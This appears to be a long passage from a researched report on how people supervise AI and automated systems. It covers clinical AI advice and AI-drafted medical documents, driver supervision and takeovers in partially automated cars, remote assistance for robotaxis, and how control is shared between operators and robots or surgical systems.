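Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult in the unadjusted figures, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The reversal probably reflects how unevenly the clinics were divided between the groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult but only 9% of the others, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13% respectively. If treatment failed more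 often at clinics like Zimmerman, the unadjusted figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Michigan Public (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not significant, but did not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Because the result changed direction when adjusted, it is weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, an optimistic target. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told reporters that such failures "are just too rare in primary care". According to Michigan Public, a trial would need about 139,000 people.

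In a sample of 2,000 visits, a panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the documented diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI Consult higher than those of officers without it. But the two groups did equally well on several tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever and diagnosing malnutrition in children. Either the improvements were too small or scattered to affect these measures, or the notes improved more than the care.

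This trial also shows how officers used the advice without extra incentives to follow it. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Since officers had completely ignored only 232 alerts, they had followed the advice at least partly in 484 or more of the criticised decisions. Taking part of a recommendation helped some sepsis specialists improve on it, but here the panel seems to have seen it mostly as doing too little. However, the panel could see the AI's advice, which may have anchored its own judgments.

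Not acting on advice can also protect patients. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 1,469 records from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. Physicians found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of them. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same early version had found no unsafe advice. At a rate of 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,500, so the two groups of reviewers must have used different standards or seen different kinds of cases. Hospitals that rely on an audit, whether a vendor's or their own, should probably know how strict the reviewers were.

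### Does working with AI erode skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI systems can mark possible growths on the live video. The doctor steers the camera, decides whether to look closer at a marked spot, and removes the growth or leaves it. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI assistance raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the first trial, the gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre.

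The Polish study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres began to use it routinely. According to Sánchez, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it.

This result would be expected if, as Bainbridge argued, operators lose abilities they no longer practise. But the Polish study was observational and did not randomly assign anyone. Once a centre has AI, doctors may use it for some patients and not others, so the unaided examinations before and after AI arrived may involve different kinds of patients. Workload, staffing or equipment may also have changed at about the same time. The study also lacked a comparison group of doctors who never had the tool, which Wang and Baiocchi's definition of deskilling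 requires, so nobody knows how much detection would have fallen without AI.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have become used to seeing growths marked on the screen and searched less thoroughly without the marks. That habit could disappear within days of working without AI, while a lost ability to recognise flat or partly hidden growths might take months to rebuild. Researchers would need to follow the doctors for longer after removing the AI to tell which had happened.

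How much this matters depends on how often doctors must work without AI. Suppose AI raises detection by 9 percentage points when it is on, the smaller of the two gains, and its routine use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Patients benefit overall if the AI is on for more than 40% of examinations. But the trials measured the benefit in doctors who may not have relied on the system for long. If doctors' own searching gets worse with use, the gain with the AI on could also shrink.

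Officers at Penda seemed to move in the opposite direction. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, since officers with the tool were making fewer mistakes before the AI responded. That is plausible, and several officers called AI Consult a learning tool. However, Penda never removed the tool to test how they performed without it. The AI also generated the alerts used to measure the improvement, so officers may partly have learned to write notes that don't trigger them.

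The order of work may explain the difference. Officers at Penda make their own decision and then get a correction with reasons, as a trainee would from a supervisor. A colonoscopy system points to the growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor gets less practice at finding growths. No trial has compared the two arrangements in the same task, so this explanation is still a guess.

### Signing what the AI has written

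When AI drafts a document, the doctor's job is to check it. In an October 2026 trial at a children's emergency department, researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results for the 117 children the researchers could analyse, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Clinicians could change anything before signing, and they edited 48 of the 58 drafts.

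Clinicians corrected some types of error far more often than others. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the record, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded incorrectly. An invented statement is easier to notice because the doctor has just seen the child and doesn't remember anything like it. A wrong expansion replaces an abbreviation the doctor did write, so it looks correct to someone who is skimming. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. The study of AI Consult's early version found the same weakness in a very different setting, where most of the model's fabrications were misread acronyms or drug names.

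The reviewers judged that none of the remaining errors had serious consequences, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But with only 58 AI drafts, the trial could have missed serious errors by chance even if they occur in one document out of 20. The trial took place at one hospital, and about a quarter of the children could not be included in the analysis.

Approving a draft is a different task from weighing a recommendation. A recommendation to give a litre of fluid involves one decision, and a doctor who disagrees knows what they disagree with. A discharge summary contains dozens of statements, and each one stands unless the doctor notices a reason to change it. The doctor may also have no opinion to compare with a particular sentence. If a draft contains three errors and the doctor has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all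 three is only about 51% (0.8³). Once the doctor signs the summary, the next clinician will read any remaining errors as the doctor's own words.

Omissions in AI-drafted summaries are even harder to catch. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4 on the records of 100 real emergency visits. Only 10% of the model's summaries contained inaccurate statements, but 42% contained fabricated information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, often from the physical examination or the history. Newer models may do better, but the type of error matters as much as the number. Checking for omissions usually means going back to the record, which takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

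Doctors can spend very little time on an AI draft. In a South Korean hospital, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without one. Song, Park and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found that the AI draft cut the median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Reviewers also scored the AI-assisted notes higher than those written without AI. However, the urgent-care journal JUCM reports that the physicians' editing slightly reduced the drafts' completeness, from 4.34 to 4.23 on a five-point scale. Some of what they deleted may have been unnecessary, but not all of their changes improved the notes.

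Average scores can also hide the few documents that nobody should sign. In a Dutch evaluation, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), reviewers rated 98% of AI-written letters as correct as those by physicians. But both reviewers trusted only 85.3% of the AI's letters, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'. They both rejected nine of the 292 AI letters and none of the physicians'. A clinician who signs several drafts a shift would see a letter like those nine every few weeks, after many that were fine.

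### Field trials and written cases

Most of these problems would have been hard to discover with written cases. Physicians who agree to take part in an experiment read the advice, so the experiment can't show that an alert appeared too late or that the patient had already left for the pharmacy. It also can't show how managers change people's responses, or whether anyone's health improved. Field trials are more realistic, but they have to be large. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare about 82 interval cancers with about 93.

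Field trials also make it difficult to see how the advice changed a particular decision. In Türkiye, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 emergency physicians to look for a collapsed lung in 20 chest X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's markings. Physicians working alone missed a subtle case in 339 readings, and in 211 of these they said they would order a CT scan after seeing the AI's alert. MASAI has no comparable figure because its published results do not include what each radiologist would have decided without the AI. Every AI answer in the Turkish experiment was correct, so it shows the benefit of following advice but not the harm of following wrong advice, which appears in the planted-error experiments described earlier.

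Missed errors are also easier to count in an experiment than in real care, where they usually leave no trace. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a simulation in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. The children's emergency department could count its missed errors only because the researchers compared the model's original drafts with the signed documents. Yesil recommends that hospitals make this comparison routinely. Penda's silent alerts serve a similar purpose for advice, since they show what the AI would have flagged for officers who never saw the alerts. Neither method is expensive, but both require the hospital to keep the AI's original output, including the parts that a clinician deleted or never saw.

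## Can a driver supervise a car that steers itself?

A driver who doubts what the car is doing may have only two seconds to respond, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's advice can usually take another minute to think. The car also keeps steering without waiting for approval, so the driver is on the loop rather than in it. The driver can therefore correct a mistake only after someone or something has noticed it, and systems differ in who or what is responsible for noticing.

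### Who has to notice a failure?

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the standard classification of driving automation. It defines six levels by the roles of the user and the system. The levels make more sense as a guide to who must notice a failure than as a ranking of how capable a car is, which is how people often read them.

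| Level | What the system does | Who must notice that it has failed | Who must then make the car safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives, under certain conditions | System | User, when the system asks |
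| 4 | Drives, under certain conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | System |

With a Level 0 warning, such as a beep when the car drifts out of its lane, the driver does all the driving, so if the beep fails to sound, the driver is usually still watching the road. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, and the driver's job is to catch its mistakes, including those the system cannot detect. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

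Level 3 shifts the job of detecting problems from the driver to the car. According to the summary of the standard in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 system must detect when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle or has a fault that affects its driving, and must then ask the user in good time to intervene. The user may look away from the road but has to stay ready to respond. The user does not have to watch for objects the system has missed, although this is a common misunderstanding. At Level 4, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody inside needs to be able to drive.

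The levels describe what designers expect of the user, so a Level 2 label is not evidence that a driver will notice a failure. The levels also apply to features rather than whole cars, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 ten minutes later. A driver who loses track of which feature is on may be supervising a system that has already stopped steering.

### Taking back control

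A takeover is the return of control from an automated system to a person. For example, a Level 3 car may be travelling at 110 km/h while its driver reads when it detects roadworks that it cannot handle and sounds a takeover request. The driver has to notice the request, look up, and work out which lane is closed, how far away the closure is and what is coming up behind. The driver then has to choose whether to brake or change lanes, and act. People can act before they have understood the scene. A driver may grab the wheel within a second and steer into a lane they have not checked.

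*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet. But the averages in individual conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when asked to take over with no emergency.

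At 110 km/h, a car travels 30.6 metres every second, or 83 metres in 2.7 seconds and 153 metres in five. A driver who takes five seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs another 67 metres to stop, or about 220 metres in all. A system designed only for the average driver would leave many slower drivers without enough distance to stop. Takeover times also underestimate how long drivers need to be ready, because most studies stop timing when the driver first brakes or steers, which can happen before the driver understands the scene. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to gain that understanding, but a driver who has been reading a book has only a few seconds.

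All of these times start from a request. In a silent failure, the system does not detect its own mistake and so makes no request, and the driver has to notice the problem from the road or the car's movement. The start of a silent failure can also look like normal driving. If a car has not begun to slow for a red light, it may be about to brake a little late, as it has before, or it may not have detected the light. Waiting to find out uses up part of the time needed to respond, but a driver who intervenes at the first doubt will often be correcting a car that was about to respond correctly, and may then learn to wait longer next time.

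### Why attention drifts

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, declines when people have little to do. Bainbridge had already argued this about control room operators. Automated steering puts ordinary drivers in the same position, but without an operator's training.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied drivers over their first weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that they at first showed signs of disengagement about as often with the system as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show those signs when using the system as they had been at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

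IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises two later studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had mostly similar results. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo for four weeks, in three groups with different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on. In the first two groups, these distractions became more common in the second half of the month. From the beginning, the third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system.

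In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot monitored attention by sensing whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half of these came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. The rate of escalation fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth as drivers learned what the sensor required, but they also looked away from the road more often around the time of the warnings and took their hands off again sooner afterwards. A manufacturer that looked only at its log of escalated warnings could mistake this change for greater attentiveness.

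Both studies were small, and the drivers chose when to switch the systems on. They may have chosen the easiest stretches of road, where distraction is less dangerous. The studies measured attention rather than crashes, so they can't show how much risk the distraction added.

As with diagnostic tools, better automation can make people less attentive and still reduce danger. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver is distracted 30% of the time. If distraction and mistakes are unrelated, 300 mistakes in a million miles will happen while the driver is distracted. If the system made a tenth as many mistakes, that number would fall to 60, even if the driver were distracted 60% of the time. A driver steering by hand would not face the system's mistakes but would make others, so only crash data can show whether supervised automation is safer than manual driving.

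### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, there to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any response so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact,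 when Herzberg was less than four metres away. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers too little and not doing enough about their complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

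So an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, but Uber had created a job in which attention was likely to lapse. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### Keeping the driver's hands on the wheel

Giving the driver something to do might prevent lapses like this. Under shared control, the driver and the car turn the steering wheel at the same time. The driver feels the car's force on the wheel, and the car senses the driver's. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time, and the driver takes over by pushing on the wheel. George, Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared the two in a driving simulator (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful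 Human Control*, 2026).

The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and drove repeatedly along a two-lane rural road, overtaking slower traffic despite oncoming cars. The simulator fixed their speed at 50 km/h, so they could only steer. After one manual run, each participant did four runs with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. In every automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and, without warning, steered into the motorcyclist's path. Without a correction from the driver, the two would have collided. Under traded control, any push above a small threshold (0.2 newton-metres) gave the driver full control of the steering, and the automation returned gradually once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

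Drivers reacted faster under shared control, corrected the car more often and needed less force. They also kept a larger minimum time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. These results favour shared control, but some are stronger than others. The researchers used different signals to detect a reaction in each mode, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time. The time-to-collision result (p = 0.03) was one of eight comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

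The study was mainly about whether drivers felt in control and which aspects of their driving correlated with that feeling. After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted 15 relationships between these ratings and the simulator's measurements, and they confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. This result (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a correction for 15 tests.

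The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so it could not have understood anyone's intentions. Drivers felt understood when the path happened to suit them. A manufacturer could produce that feeling by tuning the steering, without making the car any more responsive to what its driver wants. A driver's sense of being understood is therefore weak evidence that a car meets the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

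Another of the 15 relationships was the opposite of the one predicted. Drivers who reacted later reported more control, although a late reaction leaves less room to avoid the motorcyclist. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like the driver's own act than an early, small one. In an exploratory analysis of shared control, drivers who struggled more with the automation felt more in control. Neither result is strong, since the p-value for the first is 0.014 and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. If the results hold up, people may judge how much control they have by how much effort they make.

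Participants generally rated shared control higher for control, safety and trust. They felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference. They had been told to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and they seem to have accepted this responsibility regardless of what the steering allowed them to do.

The study has several limits, most of which George and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were aged 23 to 36, came from the university's own community, could not brake and were in no danger. Both modes were simple versions, and traded control had none of the sounds or requests that a commercial system might use. Above all, the researchers warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it then did something dangerous in every run, each of which lasted less than two minutes. A driver whose car last made a serious mistake three months ago has far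 less reason to stay alert. The experiment shows how people correct failures they expect, but unexpected failures are the hard part of supervision.

A survey of car owners gives some support for shared control outside the laboratory. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compared owners whose systems switch off when the driver steers with owners whose systems tolerate small adjustments. Owners in the second group were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. However, the survey recorded only what drivers said they would do, and cautious people may prefer particular makes of car. Most owners in both groups believed that their system allowed shared steering, so many in the first group were wrong about how their own car would respond.

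### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A driver who supervises imperfectly may still crash less often than one who steers unaided. Cicchino (2024) tested this in *Convenience or safety system?* using police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 and BMWs from 2013–17. According to a summary by IIHS (2024), Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle in front 49% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 54% when cruise control that keeps a set distance was added, and 62% with automatic lane centering as well, which makes it a Level 2 system.

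Lane centering is unlikely to have caused the roughly 17% reduction in the remaining crashes that these figures suggest (0.38/0.46 = 0.83). Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slow roads as on fast ones, even though drivers mainly use these systems on fast roads and Nissan's lane centering works below 37 mph only behind another vehicle. The differences were also largest in the dark, and Rogues with the system were more likely to have good headlights. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. A separate analysis of insurance claims also found no additional benefit for either make.

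The data do not record whether the system was on at the time of a crash, which would hide a modest benefit or harm. The cars are also old now, and newer systems may do better. Still, if partial automation had prevented a large share of motorway crashes, the effect should have been larger on motorways than elsewhere.

Tesla's own statistics suggest a much bigger effect, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the company counted one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. Suppose that cars crash once every 5 million miles on motorways and once every 700,000 miles in towns, with or without Autopilot. If people use Autopilot only on motorways, and do 80% of their unaided driving in towns, they will crash once every 5 million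 miles with it and once every 845,000 miles without it. Autopilot would then appear about six times as safe even though it had no effect on crashes.

The company's claims about FSD, which also works on city streets, have drawn similar criticism. In a June 2026 letter to the US road-safety regulator, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the statistics behind those claims misleading and incomplete.

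That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been looking at specific ways FSD fails. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas that may not obey traffic signals and stop signs. An earlier investigation, opened in October 2024, concerns sun glare, fog and dust, which can blind the cameras FSD relies on. NHTSA upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis after counting nine crashes, one of them fatal. Newsday reported the upgrade in March 2026 and noted that experts and regulators have called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading.

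According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The regulator found that FSD's software for detecting degraded camera images did not warn drivers when glare or fog had blinded the cameras. The Delft researchers simulated this kind of silent failure. Glare and fog are likely to impair the driver's view too, which makes the failure harder for the driver to notice.

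The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody knows how many times drivers in the same conditions took over without incident. The regulator also suspects that Tesla under-reported crashes of this type. The investigations show that the failures happen and can kill people, but not whether people drive more safely with FSD than without it.

### When the human is the adviser

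A robotaxi has no driver to supervise it. When its software reaches a situation it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a person in an office. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the person offers information or advice, but the software makes the driving decision and can override the advice. This is the reverse of a clinic, where the software advises and the clinician decides. In remote driving, however, the distant person operates the vehicle directly.

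Waymo, whose cars are at Level 4, described its practice in *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, which is roughly 340 miles an hour for every agent. Agents could not watch all that driving, and Waymo does not ask them to. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool. The car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the car resolves most of its questions before anyone replies.

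Other companies describe a similar division of labour. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that staff at Aurora, a driverless lorry company, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it should make itself safe, for instance by leaving the motorway. May Mobility wrote that its vehicles must approve any suggestion before acting on it, and can adjust, delay or reject it.

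*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports the findings of an inquiry into seven developers. In their answers, all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene and gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why that assurance is hard to keep. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo car stopped on the morning of 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it illegally. Nobody was hurt.

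Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because its own classification was uncertain. The mistake resembles the commission errors of doctors who gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice, except that here the car gave up a correct first answer after wrong advice from a human. A rule that the car must stay stopped when its own sensors suggest a school bus would have prevented this error, but would also cause some needless waiting behind ordinary buses.

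In the report, the senator asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely, because this agent was in Michigan and the car was standing still in front of a stationary bus. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, and one-way delays there average 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the US. Delay matters more for remote driving, and research cited in the report suggests that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous.

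Tesla said in a letter published with Interiano's that its remote operators may take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a more restricted tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla's remote operators have crashed cars even at low speeds. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while a remote operator was driving, in July 2025 and January 2026. In the first, the operator took over at the request of a safety monitor in the car, then drove up a kerb and into a metal fence. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third crash, in May 2026, in which an operator who was helping a car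 out of a dead-end road drove it into a tree stump. It is hard to estimate a crash rate from these three cases, since Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators drive. But like Level 3 drivers, all remote operators take over a situation they have not been following. They also see it through cameras and cannot feel the car move.

Remote staff can also help after the software has done what it can. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph before hitting a child, who had minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

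IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This is much stronger evidence of a benefit than anything IIHS found for partial automation. However, the result is for the cars and their remote agents together, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it depends on the agents without the figures that the companies withheld from the Senate inquiry.

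## Who decides when people and robots act together?

The remote agents who help driverless cars mostly answer questions and leave the driving to the software. People who work with other robots may have much more control, or less. A fire brigade's robot in a burning building, for example, could work with people in four ways. Under direct teleoperation, an operator outside steers it with a joystick, and it makes only the movements the operator commands. Under shared control, as in the Delft driving simulator, software adds its own command, perhaps to keep the robot away from a wall. A supervised robot plans its own search while the operator watches and can step in. A robot that has found a way out can also advise the people inside, who choose whether to follow it.

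How a person overrides a robot depends on how the two work together. A teleoperator controls the robot directly, so there is nothing to override. Under shared control, the operator and the robot's software both send commands to the same motors, and the operator's must take priority. A supervisor must notice a bad plan and interrupt it, while a person following a robot only has to walk a different way.

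### Blending two commands

The simplest form of shared control takes a weighted average. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, write the rule as

u = (1 − a) × human command + a × robot command

where u is the movement the robot makes and a is the weight on its own command. When a is 0, the person is teleoperating the robot, and when a is 1, the robot is fully autonomous. Some researchers put the weight on the human command instead, as in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), so a weight of 0.7 can mean opposite things in different papers.

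Suppose a is 0.7, and the person asks a robot arm to turn +10 degrees while the robot's own command is −10. The result is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4, so the arm turns away from where the person is steering it. If the joystick can't ask for more than 10 degrees, the person has no way to turn the arm in the right direction. In general, if the largest possible commands are H for the human and R for the robot, the person can always determine the direction only if

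a < H / (H + R)

which is 0.5 when the two are equal. Even then, the person may not get the movement they want. With a at 0.3, the arm in the example would turn +4 degrees instead of +10. Final authority therefore requires that the person be able to bring a down to zero, quickly and however confident the robot is, and keep it there.

Smith and colleagues' system comes close to this. It lowers a when the person pushes harder, when the two commands point in different directions, and when the robot is less certain. While the person is intervening, the system aims for a = f(S) × f(C), where

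f(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (w − M − 0.5)))

M is how hard the person is pushing, from 0 to 1. S is the similarity of the two commands, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction), and C is the robot's confidence, from 0 to 1. When the commands are opposed, f(S) is nearly zero, so even a fully confident robot must give way. A full push also brings the target below 0.0001, even when the robot is fully confident and the commands agree.

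To avoid a jolt, the system moves a only halfway to its target at each step. In the conflict above, a would fall from 0.7 to 0.35, then 0.175, then 0.09, and the arm's movement would change from −4 degrees to +3, +6.5 and about +8. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot typically took 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely with this method. It took 0.15 seconds when the person got complete control as soon as they intervened, and 1.15 seconds when a stayed at 0.5. The robot's plan keeps half the control when a is fixed at 0.5, so the 1.15 seconds presumably includes time for that plan to change to match the person's. Two of the researchers, who knew the system well, operated the robot in this test.

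Smith and colleagues blended commands to get better corrections for training robots. Robots trained on blended corrections later put a can away in a cupboard by themselves in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% for robots trained on corrections that people made with full control. But when 14 novices used the system, the weight on the robot's command (a) averaged 0.57 during their interventions, so the robot's command counted slightly more than the person's even while the person was correcting the robot. That may be harmless when the two largely agree, but describing the resulting movement as the person's own would be misleading.

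Blending a safe human command with a safe robot command can also produce an unsafe path, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out. If the person steers left around a pillar and the robot steers right, the average leads into the pillar. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes two alternatives. The system can switch control entirely between the person and the robot, or solve an optimisation problem, for example by changing the person's command only when a collision would otherwise become inevitable. This second approach leaves the person in control almost all the time but takes away their final say in an emergency. That may be worthwhile if the robot predicts collisions reliably.

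According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), the hard part of blending is choosing the weight in the formula, which depends on the task, the user's intentions and the robot's uncertainty. Software usually has to estimate all three, so it is also estimating how much control the person should have.

### What a surgeon controls

Surgical robots cover most of this range. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains that researchers often describe them with six levels modelled on those for cars. Yang and colleagues set out a widely used version in 2017.

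| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no autonomy) | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Every movement |
| 1 (assistance) | Steadies or restricts the instruments | Every movement, within those restrictions |
| 2 (task autonomy) | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Which task to do, and when to start and stop |
| 3 (conditional autonomy) | Proposes plans and carries out the chosen one | The choice of plan, and whether to take over |
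| 4 (high autonomy) | Plans and performs an operation under supervision | Whether to intervene |
| 5 (full autonomy) | Plans and performs an operation alone | Nothing during the operation |

Most commercial systems are still at Level 0, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* reports that surgeons keep authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeovers.

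Research systems have gone further. *ArthroCut* (2026) recounts that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched soft tissue in living animals under supervision, more consistently than human surgeons. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes STAR as blending the surgeon's control with its own according to how certain the system is. This works well if the robot's certainty is a good guide to its accuracy. If the robot is certain but wrong, it will have too much control unless the surgeon can reduce its share directly.

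In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal. It completed this part without human control on all eight pig gallbladders, which were outside the animals' bodies and which it had not seen in training. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, reports 17 steps per gallbladder, with pauses for people to load clips and change tools.

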